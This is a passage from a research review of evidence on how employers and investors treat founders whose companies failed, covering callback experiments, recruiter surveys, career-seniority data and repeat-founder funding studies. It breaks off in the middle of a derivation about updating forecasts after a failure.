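In the abstract of an earlier version of the paper, Kacperczyk and Younkin wrote that employers considered founders less competent and a worse fit. The published abstract mentions commitment and fit instead. Younkin had also said that employers worry a founder is applying because the company didn't work out, and take this as a sign of limited skill. The experiment couldn't test that inference, because it compared founders with non-founders, not failed founders with successful ones. Some of the 35% penalty could therefore come from recruiters assuming that the founder's company had failed.

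### What recruiters object to

Surveys are weaker evidence than field experiments, because the recruiters answering them have no vacancy to fill and may give the answer that sounds best. But surveys can cover situations that are hard to stage with real employers, and they let recruiters give reasons. *Entrepreneurs not wanted* (Waddingham and Zachary, 2023) reports a survey of more than 700 hiring professionals, supplemented with the experiences of seven former entrepreneurs who had found jobs. Former business owners, whether they had sold or closed their business, were less likely to get an interview than applicants with only traditional experience.

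This is the closest thing to a second test of the failure penalty, and it also found none. Unlike in Botelho and Chang's study, successful founders fared no worse than failed ones. Selling and closing are only rough proxies for success and failure, though, since an owner may sell a struggling business for very little or close a profitable one to move house.

Recruiters mostly worried about what the applicant would do next. They feared that a former owner would leave to start another company and take colleagues, clients and methods along. One said that a wish to start a business was generally a red flag, because the employer invested a lot in each hire. Others expected trouble from someone used to making all the decisions. Some doubted founders' skills, but usually only whether they would transfer. For example, a former bakery owner who applied for a front-office job was told it was a pity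 that the company wasn't hiring bakers.

Waddingham and Zachary also found less bias against former owners when the job seemed entrepreneurial and offered a lot of autonomy, such as developing new business, than when it had many rules to follow, such as legal compliance. If recruiters simply thought that founders were less able, we would expect the bias to extend to new business development, which is also hard. The pattern makes more sense if recruiters were asking whether founders suited the particular job. That is closer to Canidio and Legros's horizontal talent than to a single scale of ability.

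Jie Feng and three colleagues found that recruiters were less likely to recommend former business owners than other candidates with practically the same qualifications. In their experiment, summarised by Rutgers University in *Study reveals hiring bias against former business owners* (2024), 219 people with corporate recruiting experience each saw a job description and three invented résumés and made a hiring recommendation. The researchers ran the experiment before and after the pandemic and got much the same result. Danni Wang, one of the four, attributed the reluctance to a fear of hiring people who are used to taking risks and deciding for themselves.

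Fortune (2024) reported that 60% of the recruiters responded less favourably to a former entrepreneur. This is less dramatic than it sounds, because about half would rate the founder lower by chance if recruiters had no systematic preference and never rated two applicants equally.

The evidence from outside the United States concerns self-employment more broadly. *Self-Employed but Looking* (2012) describes a British experiment in which researchers sent applications from two equally qualified candidates to each of a set of human-resources vacancies. The formerly self-employed candidate systematically received fewer responses. Economists may therefore overestimate what entrepreneurs could earn if they gave up, because they often assume that an entrepreneur could easily get a job at the market wage.

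The largest experiment is also the most recent to appear, although its data are from 2017. For *Is Self-employment a Career Trap?*, Asanov and Mavlikeeva (2025) sent more than 8,000 invented résumés to employers in Russia, four per vacancy in random order, to compare self-employed applicants with people who had worked for a company. The jobs included managerial posts in finance, advertising and information technology, and less senior ones such as accounting associate, event planner and IT technician. In the version published in 2026, they report that the penalty was concentrated in the less senior jobs, where the self-employed received 28% fewer callbacks. They suggest that running a business teaches people a little of everything, which helps a manager but leaves a specialist short of the skills the job requires. Employers also seemed to doubt that the self-employed would behave as an associate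 should.

In the 2025 version, the penalty grew with the time an applicant had been self-employed. Waddingham and Zachary likewise found that former owners' chances fell the longer they had been out of traditional employment. This is another sign that these recruiters were reacting to something other than failure, such as habits of independence or outdated skills. A penalty for failure should shrink with time, because a business that lasted for years is, if anything, less of a failure than one that closed within months. The evidence is indirect, because neither result isolates how well the business had done.

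### Recruiters who see themselves as founders

How much a founder loses also depends on who reads the résumé. In *Are entrepreneurs penalized during job searches?*, Ding, Lee and Shapiro (2023) asked 275 people with recruiting experience to choose one of four candidates from their résumés. Two had last worked as founders and two as executives. The researchers checked that the résumés were otherwise similar and assigned the last job at random. Founders were 23% to 29% less likely to be chosen, depending on the statistical method.

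The researchers also asked the recruiters how strongly they had considered starting a company themselves. Among those with no such ambition, a founder's odds of being the top choice were about 60% lower than an executive's. The gap was smaller, and statistically weaker, among recruiters who had thought seriously about starting one. A recruiter's interest in starting a company made more difference in small firms than in large ones. Ding and her colleagues suggest that recruiters favour people who resemble themselves, and that those in large firms are less free to act on this preference. According to the Strategic Management Society's summary, large companies have more people assessing each candidate and more requirements to meet.

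A second study, with 325 undergraduate business students, looked at what sympathetic evaluators valued in founders. Students who leaned towards entrepreneurship gave founders higher marks for competence, leadership and impact, but not for success. The result for success surprised Shapiro, because people often presume that a founder looking for a job has failed. She took it to support the idea that sympathetic evaluators identify with founders, not that they judge failure differently. The participants were students rather than recruiters, so the result is only suggestive.

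In Feng's experiment, recruiters were more willing to take a chance on a former owner if they had been entrepreneurs themselves, were new to their company, or were women. Feng believes that newcomers feel less bound by the company's norms and that women are more open to applicants with a different background. Neither being new nor being a woman implies special knowledge of how hard it is to run a business. If the main problem were that recruiters misjudge this difficulty, only the former entrepreneurs would have a clear reason to be more lenient.

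But researchers cannot randomly assign ambitions or career histories to recruiters. Recruiters who dream of starting a company may be younger, more optimistic or employed in livelier industries, and any of these could explain their choices. The experiments therefore give much stronger evidence that recruiters on average prefer non-founders than that using different recruiters would remove that preference. Ding and her colleagues still recommend that companies hoping to hire former founders choose entrepreneurial recruiters, and say that large companies will probably need to train their recruiters as well.

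### What a callback leaves out

Unlike the invented founders in a field experiment, real founders can choose where to apply. A sensible one would avoid compliance departments and look for jobs that reward independence. Real founders can also ask former investors, customers and colleagues for introductions. Botelho told Moser that failed founders still have a market for their talent and should think about how to use their networks. The average loss could therefore be smaller among real founders than among invented ones.

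Botelho said a chief executive who met every applicant might react very positively to founders. Many executives say they want entrepreneurial staff, but Chang sees a conflict between that wish and the incentives of the recruiters who screen applications. Recruiters may get the blame if an unusual hire leaves within a year, and little credit if that person has a good idea. They can also turn down applicants who have an introduction. In Botelho's experience, recruiters can stop almost any application unless somebody very senior insists on the hire.

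The candidates were also junior. Botelho and Chang invented people at the start of their careers, and Kacperczyk and Younkin's were 27. Botelho noted that the result might have been different if his and Chang's founder had been 45 or had started three companies. The Russian data give some reason to expect a milder reaction for managerial jobs, where broad experience is more useful. An older founder would also have a longer record as an employee, which might reassure a recruiter about fit, but a third company might confirm the suspicion that the candidate won't stay.

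A callback is only the first step towards a job. Founders may do well in interviews, where they can explain why the company closed and why they now want to work for someone else. But the interviewer may also share the recruiter's doubts. Even groups that are equally likely to get interviews can be hired at different rates. One recruiter told Botelho and Chang that his clients interviewed many women and minority candidates but did not hire them at the same rate. In *Moving Forward or Falling Back*, Botelho, Fehder and Miric (2023) criticise both American field experiments, including the one Botelho worked on, for measuring callbacks rather than hiring, and call for data on the jobs that former founders actually get. If the callback rates for software engineers are typical, failed founders would have to turn interviews into offers one and a half times as often as non-founders to receive the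 same number of offers.

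## What jobs the founders of failed companies get

*Failing Just Fine* (Amornsiripanitch, Gompers and colleagues, 2023) followed real founders who had raised venture capital in the United States, from the job they left to the one they took afterwards. Founders of failed companies typically moved into more senior jobs than the ones they had left, and ended up ahead of people whose careers had been similar until then. Employers in the callback experiments, by contrast, preferred applicants who had never founded anything.

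### Turning job titles into a measure of rank

Pay is a poor guide to rank across industries, since a senior academic may earn less than a junior banker. Amornsiripanitch and colleagues therefore measured how long people usually take to reach each job. They used more than 130 million American résumés, which the data company Lightcast had collected from a professional networking site. For a job title *t* in industry *j* at a company in size group *k*, they defined seniority as

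*S*(*t*, *j*, *k*) = median of *T*(*i*, *t*, *j*, *k*) over everyone *i* who has held that job

Here *T* is the number of years from person *i*'s college graduation to when they first held the job. Each of the five size groups covers about a fifth of all employees.

At the largest information-technology companies, a software engineer has a seniority of 5, a lead software engineer 12 and a chief executive 21. Everyone in the same job gets the same score, so a lead engineer gets 12 whether they took five years to reach the job or twenty. Young people who already hold senior jobs have risen unusually fast, and counting them would make those jobs look too junior. The researchers therefore scored middle-ranking jobs using only people who graduated before 2010, and the most senior jobs using only those who graduated before 2000.

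The scores look sensible in simple checks. They rise with wages, and the median person's highest score is 12. People with an MBA from one of five elite business schools reach a highest score of 19 on average, compared with 14 for people without an MBA.

### Founders and their peers

The researchers linked the résumés to VentureSource, a database of nearly all venture capital investments up to early 2019. Just before founders started their companies, their jobs were already 2.0 to 2.9 years more senior than those of people who had left similar colleges at about the same time and begun in similar jobs. Comparing founders with everyone else would therefore have been misleading.

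For the main comparison, the researchers therefore also required a founder's peers to have held a job of the same seniority, in the same industry, at the time of the founder's last job before the company. The table gives the results in years of seniority. The last column gives ranges because the results vary with which other characteristics, such as gender and degrees, the researchers controlled for.

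| Fate of the company | Founders | Job before | Job after | Rise | Lead over matched peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 1,638 | 15.42 | 18.90 | 3.48 | 3.9 to 4.2 |
| Failed | 6,876 | 14.74 | 17.20 | 2.47 | 2.9 to 3.2 |
| Still active when the founder left | 3,448 | 14.52 | 16.31 | 1.79 | 2.7 |

Founders as a group thus got jobs 2.7 to 4.2 years more senior than their peers' jobs, with wages an estimated 14% to 24% higher.

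Founders whose companies had failed still did worse than founders whose companies had succeeded. Their later jobs were 1.4 to 1.7 years less senior, and their estimated wages were 4% to 7% lower. Amornsiripanitch and colleagues regard the difference in seniority as small, but it is about half of the failed founders' lead over their peers. The wage gap counts as stigma under Landier's definition, but evaluators' reactions need not explain all of it. Founders who have taken a company public have usually run a larger organisation than those whose company never got that far, and may be qualified for bigger jobs.

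California does not appear to treat failed founders more leniently. Founders of successful companies there got jobs that ranked about half a year higher than those of successful founders elsewhere, but location made almost no difference for founders of failed companies. The gap between success and failure was therefore, if anything, wider in California, the opposite of what Silicon Valley's reputation would suggest. The estimated difference in the gap is imprecise and significant only at the 10% level.

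### How often venture-backed companies fail

Amornsiripanitch and colleagues say that more than 75% of venture-backed start-ups ultimately fail. In their own sample, 81% of the founders whose companies had reached an outcome had failed. Both figures are far above the 40% of deals that *High-risk high-reward philanthropy* reports as losing money, at least partly because their definition of failure is broader. They count a company as failed if it goes bankrupt or out of business, if a buyer pays less than investors had put in, or if it is still private and has raised no money for three years.

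The failed group makes up 57% of the founders in the sample. According to the paper's appendix, 11% of founders had companies that went bankrupt, shut down or sold off their assets, and another 18% had companies that sold for less than the total investment. About half of the failed group must therefore have qualified in some other way, most of them presumably by the last criterion, that their companies had stopped raising money. A company may stop because nobody will invest, or because it is profitable and doesn't need to raise more. Counting founders of profitable companies as failures would make failure look less damaging than it is.

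*Study reveals hiring bias against former business owners* gives a failure rate of nearly 50% within five years for new businesses of all kinds. Venture-backed companies have to repay their investors, not just stay open, to avoid counting as failures, so a higher failure rate among them wouldn't show that they are more fragile.

### Doubts about the size of the lead

Some of the titles with the highest scores are advisory roles, which employers don't fill in the ordinary way. A strategic advisor scores 28 and a member of a scientific advisory board 31, because people usually take such roles late in their careers. But a founder whose company has just closed can start advising a friend's start-up the following week. Advisors, advisory board members and mentors make up 4.5% of the jobs founders took next. If each scored 28, instead of the 15 that was typical before founding, these roles alone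 would add 0.6 years to founders' average rise.

The most common next job was chief executive, at 13%. Some of these chief executives may have been running new companies of their own, which requires no employer's approval. Amornsiripanitch and colleagues note that most people who reach senior jobs quickly are self-employed or own the small firm where they hold the title.

Another problem with the comparison is that every founder had just changed jobs, which people often do to move up, but the matching didn't require their peers to have changed jobs too. The peers' average seniority rose only from 14 to 14.5, while the founders' rose to 17.5, so part of the founders' lead may be the ordinary gain from switching employers. The appendix also compares founders with a wider group of people who had only started their careers in a similar way. Failed founders' seniority rose by only 1.8 years more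 than that group's, and their estimated wages grew about 5% more.

The wage figures add little independent support because the researchers did not observe anyone's pay. They gave each job the median wage for its occupation and industry in US government statistics. If an employer made a former founder a vice president but paid them 20% less than the other vice presidents, the estimate would be the same.

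Missing founders are less of a problem than they first appear. The researchers found résumés for 33,130 of about 55,000 founders, and only 12,043 of those listed jobs both before and after the company. Many of the others were still running it. Where the company had already succeeded or failed, almost 90% of founders listed a later job. Even if a tenth of failed founders were missing and all of them took jobs ten years below their peers, the average lead would only fall from 2.9 years to 1.6. More founders dropped out of the sample because they had no clear earlier job, for example because they started a company straight from university. They have no previous career to fall back on, so the results may not apply to them.

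The paper's central finding has changed little across its versions, which are all working papers. Amornsiripanitch, Gompers and colleagues (2022) used 5 million résumés in the first version. The detailed figures above come from the January 2023 version. In the latest version, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia issued in August 2023, Abbott, Amornsiripanitch and colleagues (2023) again place founders about three years above their peers, and failed founders also above their peers.

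### Funding as a credential

Matching people by their jobs cannot remove the most important difference between these founders and their peers, which is that professional investors had vetted and backed the founders. Investors may have picked people who would have risen anyway, which would make the founders' lead a selection effect. Recruiters may also treat the investment as a recommendation.

Bayes' rule shows how such a recommendation can outweigh a failure. Suppose that half of all comparable managers are able, but 80% of the people investors fund are. In the earlier example, able people failed at the risky project 70% of the time and everyone else 90% of the time. A failure lowers the estimated probability that a funded founder is able only from 0.80 to 0.76, while a success raises it to 0.92. The failed founder still looks better than a manager whom no investor has assessed, at 0.50,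 but worse than the successful founder. The career data show the same ordering, which can arise without any generosity from employers.

Amornsiripanitch and colleagues favour this explanation, though they allow that founders may also learn useful skills or meet useful people. They found that the lead over peers was about 0.8 years smaller for founders from elite colleges. This would be expected if employers learn less from funding when a founder already has a prestigious degree. But graduates of elite colleges may also have had less room to rise.

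If start-up experience were valuable in itself, employees should benefit from it too. *Do Startup Employees Earn More in the Long Run?* (Sorenson, Dahl and colleagues, 2021) used official earnings records to follow people in Denmark for ten years after they changed employers. Those who joined companies no more than four years old earned about 17% less over the decade than those who joined large, established firms. Nearly half of the difference arose because start-ups hired people who would have earned less anywhere.

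People who joined a start-up before it had 50 employees earned 10% to 15% less than comparable workers, while those who joined later earned 2% to 4% more. Start-ups often failed and left their early employees unemployed, and these people then tended to move to other small firms, which pay less. *Venture Capital Cycles and the Startup Labor Market* (Bai, 2025) similarly found that people in science and engineering jobs who joined start-ups when local venture capital was booming advanced more slowly in their careers over the next two to five years. People in business and management were less affected.

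Early employees go through the same collapse as founders, but no investor has vouched for them personally. The Danish and American results suggest that the experience alone is not worth much to the next employer. Founders do different work from their employees, though, and may learn more from it.

### Owners without venture capital

Most business owners never raise venture capital, and the evidence about their later careers is mixed. According to Amornsiripanitch and colleagues, Bruce and Schuetze (2004) found that Americans earned less when they returned to paid work after self-employment. The loss was mostly among people who had become self-employed because they had lost a job. They may already have had poor job prospects, so the loss is not clear evidence that employers penalized them for having run a business.

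Reviewers disagree about what Baptista and colleagues (2012) found in Portugal. Amornsiripanitch and colleagues cite the paper as evidence of a wage penalty, while Sorenson and colleagues cite it as evidence that former entrepreneurs rise in rank faster and earn more than similar people who never left employment. The reviewers may have had different results in mind, since rank and pay need not move together, but their descriptions of pay conflict.

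Luzzi and Sasson (2016) separated business owners in Norway by how their companies had done. Amornsiripanitch and colleagues report that former entrepreneurs in that study earned a premium if they left a successful firm or one in a more innovative industry, but not if they left a poorly performing one. Failed founders in Norway apparently gained nothing, whereas failed founders with venture capital in the United States seemed to gain about three years of seniority. The comparison is rough because the measures differ, but it fits the idea that the American founders' advantage came from being funded.

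These later jobs help determine whether starting a company is worthwhile. Gustavo Manso made this point in a 2016 paper, *Experimentation and the Returns to Entrepreneurship*, which treats founding a company as an experiment that people can abandon. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a job pays 100 a year for ten years, while a company would pay its founder 60 a year for the first two. After that, the company has a 20% chance of paying 200 a year and an 80% chance of still paying 60.

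- A founder who could never go back would expect 824 over the decade, against 1,000 from the job.
- A founder who can return to the old salary after two years expects 1,080, so the attempt is worth making.
- If employers pay returning founders 85 instead of 100, the expected total drops to 984, and the attempt is no longer worth making.

In this example, a pay cut of just over 12% on returning to employment is enough to change the decision. Economists who look only at what people earn while running a company will miss the value of being able to leave. Most earlier research found low financial returns to entrepreneurship, though Amornsiripanitch and colleagues name Manso's work as an exception.

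### Men and women returning to employment

The broadest American evidence comes from Botelho and colleagues, who had career data on nearly all American workers on LinkedIn. They compared each former founder's rank before starting the company with their rank in the next job. Men were up to 23% more likely than similar women to return at a higher level than before, and 17% less likely to return at a lower one. This gap appeared at every level of the hierarchy.

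Men's advantage over women was largest when the start-up had grown significantly, so women seem to have received less credit for doing well. But women did better than men when they joined firms that employed more women. Miric, one of the three researchers, argues in the Smith School of Business article *How Much is the Experience of Female Founders Worth* that founding a company widens the gap between men and women. Proving that would require comparing founders with men and women who never founded a company, since women in ordinary jobs also receive fewer promotions than men.

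Women who founded companies did at least as well as men in the callback experiments. If they end up in lower jobs, the difference must arise elsewhere, in interviews, offers or the jobs they apply for. Amornsiripanitch and colleagues found no clear gender difference in founders' lead over their peers, but only about a tenth of their founders were women. Their estimate is compatible with anything from a half-year advantage for men to an advantage of nearly a year for women.

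### Founders hired by large AI companies

Some of the best-known recent cases come from AI. In March 2024, Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, two founders of the start-up Inflection, along with most of its staff, and put Suleyman in charge of its consumer AI products. Inflection had raised $1.3 billion the year before, but its chatbot had far fewer users than ChatGPT. In June 2024, Amazon hired David Luan and other founders of Adept, which was building software agents.

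These founders did not suffer for falling short, but they are a poor guide to anyone else's prospects. Suleyman had already co-founded DeepMind, and Luan had been a vice president at OpenAI. Few people knew how to train large models, and the buyers also wanted the founders' teams and the right to use their technology. Neither start-up had closed when its founders left. Newspapers are also much more likely to report on a founder who joins Microsoft than one who spends a year applying for jobs after their AI company shuts.

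### Why few callbacks and good jobs can go together

The callback experiments and the career data cover different people looking for different work. Botelho and Chang's invented founders applied for entry-level software engineering jobs. Only 0.7% of the real founders in *Failing Just Fine* became software engineers after leaving their companies. Their most common job was vice president before founding and chief executive afterwards. An employer may well doubt that a former founder would be happy in a junior job but still want to hire one to run a division.

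This could also explain why successful founders did worse than failed ones in Botelho and Chang's experiment but got better jobs in the career data. For senior jobs, having built a valuable company is relevant experience, and employers worry much less that a candidate is overqualified. Failure may therefore hurt a founder's chances only slightly for a junior job but more for a top one.

Real founders can also avoid the recruiters who would screen them out. About 1% became entrepreneurs-in-residence, a post that venture capital firms typically give to people they already know who are looking for their next idea. Advisory roles also usually come through personal contacts. Debi Creasman, who runs a recruiting firm, told Fortune that former entrepreneurs must explain "the elephant in the room", meaning the usual doubts about fit. An investor who introduces a founder can answer those doubts before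 anyone reads the résumé.

Even founders who apply cold and get few callbacks may end up with a good job, since they need only one good offer. They may have to send more applications and wait longer to get it. Career data would largely miss this longer search. Almost 80% of the founders in *Failing Just Fine* reported a job or a course of study in every year of their careers, which suggests that few were idle for long. But a résumé that lists only years doesn't show a search of several months, and founders can list a period of unemployment as consulting.

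The effect of the funding itself is harder to separate from the other ways these founders differ. Researchers could test it by sending employers two versions of a failed founder's résumé, only one of which names a well-known investor. If naming the investor raised the callback rate to that of people who had never founded a company, recruiters would be responding to the credential. If it made no difference, contacts and seniority would be more likely to explain the good jobs. Without such a test, the callback experiments are a better guide than *Failing Just Fine* for a junior founder who never raised money and has no one to make introductions.

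## How investors treat a second attempt

A founder whose company has failed can try to raise money for a new one instead of looking for a job. Whether investors should fund the new company depends first on whether a founder who has failed once is likely to fail again.

### Whether failure predicts failure

*Performance persistence in entrepreneurship* (Gompers, Kovner and colleagues, 2010) provides the best-known American evidence. It uses VentureSource, the database behind *Failing Just Fine*, to study 8,753 founders of 3,796 companies that had raised venture capital by 2000. Of these founders, 708 started at least one more venture-backed company. The researchers counted a company as a success if, by December 2007, it had gone public (sold shares on a stock exchange) or filed to do so. The results were similar when they also counted companies sold for more than $50 million.

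After adjustment for differences such as industry, year and location, the chance of success with a new company was 30.3% for founders who had succeeded before, 21.8% for founders who had failed before and 20.9% for first-time founders. The 0.9-point gap between failed and first-time founders could easily be due to chance, because its margin of error runs from about 3 points in favour of first-time founders to about 4 points in favour of failed founders.

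Repeat founders in this sample were 4 percentage points more likely to succeed than first-time founders, but nearly all of that advantage came from those who had already succeeded. Founders who had failed before were no more likely to fail than first-time founders, but they didn't seem to have learned much from failing either.

The failed founders in the sample had persuaded a venture capitalist to back them a second time, so they are not typical of everyone who fails. Gompers and colleagues suspect that investors turned away the weakest. If so, the near-equal success rates of failed and first-time founders are about what good screening would produce. If investors held failure against founders too strongly, they would back only exceptional ones, who would do better than first-time founders. If investors were too lenient, the failed founders they backed would do worse. This is a crude test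 because it compares average founders instead of borderline ones.

### Skill, luck and reputation

Past success may predict future success because some founders are more skilled than others, but other people's belief in a founder's skill could have the same effect. Engineers and customers hesitate to commit to a start-up that may not last. If they trust a founder who has succeeded before, that founder will find it easier to hire and sell at the next company, even if the first success was pure luck.

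Gompers and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by dividing each founder's first result into two parts: the success rate expected for the company's industry and founding year, and how the company did compared with that rate. Among computer start-ups, for example, 52% of those founded in 1983 went public, against 18% of those founded in 1985. Both parts predicted how the founder's next company would do. Founders whose first company had started at a good time had a 30.5% chance of succeeding with the next, compared with 23.7% for those who had started at a bad time. The first group was also more likely to choose a good time again, so the researchers regard timing as a skill.

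The estimates imply that someone who failed with a computer company founded in 1983, when half of their rivals succeeded, would be about 7 percentage points more likely to succeed next time than someone who failed with one founded in 1985. This is because choosing a good time to start raises the predicted chance of success by more than doing worse than one's rivals lowers it. If the estimates are right, evaluators may need to rethink which failures to excuse, since it seems natural to be harder on the founder from 1983.

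However, the evidence that timing is a skill is shaky. About 61% of repeat founders' later companies were in the same industry as their first, so a founder could seem to choose well twice just by staying in an industry that kept booming. When the researchers controlled for both industry and year, the persistence in founders' timing was no longer statistically significant, though this is a demanding test because the controls leave little variation in timing to explain.

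A study of investors gives more reason to suspect luck. *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success* (Nanda, Samila and Sorenson, 2018) examined American venture capital firms' investments from 1961 to 2008. For each additional company that went public among a firm's first ten investments, the share of its later investments that went public was about 1.6 percentage points higher. About one in five investments went public, so this was an 8% increase. The advantage faded but lasted for a decade or more.

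Early success came largely from investing in the right industry and region at the right time. But when successful firms entered industries and regions new to them, they chose no better than other firms. To remove the effect of a firm's skill at picking companies, Nanda and colleagues looked at how well other investors had done in the same markets at the same time. The early success they could predict from those results was followed by just as much later success.

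An early success did improve the firm's access to deals. Other investors invited it to join them more often, and it could wait until a start-up had made some progress before investing. Most of the firm's remaining advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for these changes. They conclude that founders and other investors mistake early luck for ability and offer the lucky firm better opportunities, which make it more successful.

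Luck may not matter equally for founders and investors. But if something similar happens to founders, an unlucky first failure could do lasting harm even when it reveals nothing about their ability. People would be less willing to work with the founder, the next company would suffer as a result, and its poor performance would seem to justify their reluctance.

### Restarted businesses in Germany

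Outside venture capital, failed founders do worse than beginners. Gottschalk and Müller (2022), in *A second chance for failed entrepreneurs*, used a representative survey of German firms founded between 2005 and 2015. They compared 1,372 firms whose founders had previously gone bankrupt or closed a business with 8,285 firms run by first-time founders. Seven years after founding, 52% of the failed founders' new firms had survived, compared with 67% of the beginners' firms.

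The gap remained after the researchers controlled for education, industry experience, funding and many other differences. In any given year, a failed founder's new firm was 3.8 percentage points less likely to survive than a beginner's. For founders who had been through a bankruptcy, the difference was more than 6 percentage points. Neither desperation nor boldness seems to explain the gap. Only 17% of failed founders said they had started the new firm for lack of alternatives, a slightly smaller share than among beginners, and the gap persisted when the researchers controlled for a taste for risky projects.

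Gottschalk and Müller expected the opposite, since founders can learn from failure and most theories predict that only the more able will try again. They conclude that the founders who restarted probably had below-average talent, and that what they had learned did not make up for it. They also suggest that overconfidence leads some less talented founders to try again. The European Commission had promoted second chances, assuming that failed founders do better the next time. Gottschalk and Müller would limit such help to the most promising failed founders.

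The American and German results are compatible because the two groups reached their second company in different ways. The failed founders in the American sample had to convince a venture capitalist, whereas anyone in Germany with some savings could open another business without an investor screening out weaker candidates. The German study also covers only people who founded their firm alone, while many of the Americans had co-founders who could make up for their weaknesses.

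The studies also measure success differently, by whether a firm stayed open in the German study and whether it went public in the American one. Closing an unpromising business quickly can be sensible, so a firm's shorter life isn't always a sign of poor judgement. But in Germany, founders who had failed before were also more likely than first-time founders to end in bankruptcy, which is harder to explain as a sensible decision to close.

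Stigma may explain part of the German gap. In its first year, the typical failed founder's new firm got 9% of its finance from outside, compared with 12% for a beginner's, and 22% of failed founders reported trouble with financing, compared with 16% of beginners. The researchers controlled for both, but only roughly. If a bank lent a failed founder less than the business needed, the business could close for lack of cash even if its owner was capable.

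### Who backs failed founders, and on what terms

Few founders raise venture capital twice. The numbers in Gompers and colleagues imply that about 7% of founders whose first company did not go public raised it for another, against about 12% of those whose company did. Many founders never asked, so these are not acceptance rates. Some whose companies went public were probably too rich or too busy to start again, and anyone who first raised money in 1999 had little time to return before the sample ended in 2000. Investors also may not always have known how the first company would turn out, since founders started their second company an average of only about five years after the first.

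Repeat founders, whether or not they had succeeded before, raised their first venture capital when their companies were about a year younger than those of first-time founders. When failed founders did raise money, investors valued their companies about 5% below similar companies with first-time founders, a difference small enough to be chance. Investors did not clearly place a higher value on the companies of founders who had succeeded before, either. But the researchers did not observe whether investors demanded more control over failed founders or paid out the money in smaller instalments, the kind of protection that investors rely on in Landier's model.

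An investor's own experience mattered a good deal. The next table gives the estimated chance that a company went public with an experienced investor (at the 75th percentile for past investments) and with an inexperienced one (at the 25th).

| Founders' record | All companies | Experienced investor | Inexperienced investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one had succeeded before | 30.7% | 32.2% | 31.6% |
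| At least one had failed before and none had succeeded | 21.3% | 25.9% | 17.7% |
| None had founded a venture-backed company before | 17.1% | 20.9% | 14.3% |

Companies run by founders who had failed before were 8 percentage points more likely to go public if their investor was experienced. The investor's experience made almost no difference when the founder had succeeded before. Experienced investors may be better at telling which failed founders are good, or they may give more useful help to founders who need it. Either would also explain why investors' experience mattered for first-time founders.

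Counted by company, failed founders did significantly better than first-time founders in the statistical sense, by 21.3% to 17.1%. This could mean that investors were too hard on failed founders and backed only unusually good ones. But the gap shrank to about 1 percentage point, and was no longer significant, among companies backed by the same venture capital firm. Much of it may therefore come from differences between investors.

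Only 23% of repeat founders' later companies had a backer who had also invested in the founder's earlier company. Most repeat founders therefore avoided the problem Schumacher and colleagues warn about, in which the only lender who understands a failure can charge what it likes for the next loan. When an earlier backer did invest again, the new company was about 9 percentage points more likely to go public, and this advantage was about the same whether the founder had failed or succeeded before. So earlier backers seem to learn something useful from the first company beyond whether it succeeded.

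### Whether investors separate bad luck from lack of skill

Success usually takes both skill and luck, while a lack of either can cause failure. In *How Do Investors Evaluate Past Entrepreneurial Failure?*, Zunino, Dushnitsky and Van Praag (2022) therefore argue that success is good evidence of skill but failure is only ambiguous evidence against it. One of their examples of bad luck is Bluesmart, which raised $27 million to make travel products, including a popular suitcase with a built-in lithium battery. It closed after airlines banned large lithium batteries from their cabins.

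They contrast it with Plain Vanilla Games, a mobile games company that raised $40 million and sold for $1.2 million. Its founder blamed himself for relying too heavily on a partnership with the television network NBC. But the company's prospects collapsed when NBC cancelled a show, which was not the founder's decision. If the show had been a hit, the same strategy might have looked brilliant. Even with a detailed account, it can be hard to tell whether a company failed because of poor judgment or bad luck.

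Earlier research had given conflicting results on whether failed founders find it harder to raise money, so Zunino and colleagues ran experiments on equity crowdfunding, in which many people each buy a small stake in a start-up online. In the first, 269 people with some investment experience read a pitch for a company offering a fifth of its shares for £350,000. Depending on the version, the founder was new to business, had sold a previous start-up for 11 times the money invested in it, or had founded one that failed. In some versions, a founder with a previous start-up also mentioned that it had earned them a place on *Forbes* magazine's "30 Under 30" list of promising entrepreneurs.

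Without the award, participants said they would invest about £750 in a founder who had succeeded before and £290 in one who had failed. The award raised offers to failed founders by £828 more than it raised offers to successful ones, which was enough to cancel the penalty for failure. The researchers conclude that these investors were making sensible inferences about skill and had no fixed aversion to people who had failed.

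The evidence for that conclusion is thin. Nobody invested real money, and the amounts varied so much that the main differences were only just significant, even on one-sided tests, which are easier to pass than the usual two-sided ones. The award did not significantly change how attractive participants found the investment. The estimates also imply that a failed founder with the award would attract £368 more than a successful founder with it. Neither rational inference nor aversion to failure predicts that, so it is probably noise.

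In a further experiment, participants received information about luck instead of skill, but Zunino and colleagues report that only credible information about skill removed the penalty. This is less unfair than it may sound, because bad luck can excuse a failure without showing that the founder is skilled. If airlines ban a company's only product, able and less able founders fail alike, so the failure leaves a founder in the same position as a beginner, without the evidence of skill that a success would have provided.

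The participants were also amateurs who had only a web page to go on. A venture capitalist can question the founder for hours and call former colleagues, so professional investors may be better at working out why a company failed. They may also have prejudices of their own, which an experiment with online volunteers could not detect.

### Investors who keep funding struggling companies

Investors also have to decide whether to keep funding a company that is struggling. Failure tolerance is an evaluator's willingness to keep backing a project or person after poor early results. In *Tolerance for Failure and Corporate Innovation*, Tian and Wang (2014) measured it in venture capital firms by how willing they were to keep investing in companies that were performing badly. They found that, among companies that had gone public, those with more tolerant investors were significantly more innovative,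 as judged by their patents. Tolerance mattered most for companies with a high risk of failure, where an impatient investor would be most likely to stop too soon.

The same pattern could appear even if patience had no effect, because founders with inventive ideas might seek out patient investors, or patient investors might prefer inventive companies. The measure avoids the simplest version of this problem. It describes how an investor treats its struggling companies, so a successful company's patents do not in themselves make its investor look tolerant. Tian and Wang also report that matching between tolerant investors and the most promising innovators does not explain their results.

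Tolerance could lead to more innovation in two ways. Founders may attempt bolder things when they know their investor won't abandon them at the first setback. Or they may attempt the same things as everyone else, but tolerant investors keep some slow, inventive companies alive until they go public, while other investors would have closed them. The second premise of the argument for copying start-up markets requires that tolerance change what people are willing to try, which it does only in the first case.

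Because the sample contains only companies that went public, it also leaves out much of the cost of patience. An investor who keeps ten struggling companies going for another year, at $1 million each, has spent $10 million. If only one recovers, the extra year must have added at least $10 million to its value for the investor to break even. None of this shows that tolerant investors are kinder to founders after a company has closed, since an investor might wait patiently for results and still refuse to back the same person again.

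### What one failure should tell a funder

Since a rational funder can't expect a result to raise or lower the forecast on average, the possible rise and the possible fall have to balance out. If founders don't improve with practice and a proportion *s* of them succeed, it follows that

fall in the forecast after a failure = rise after a success × *s*/(1 − *s*)

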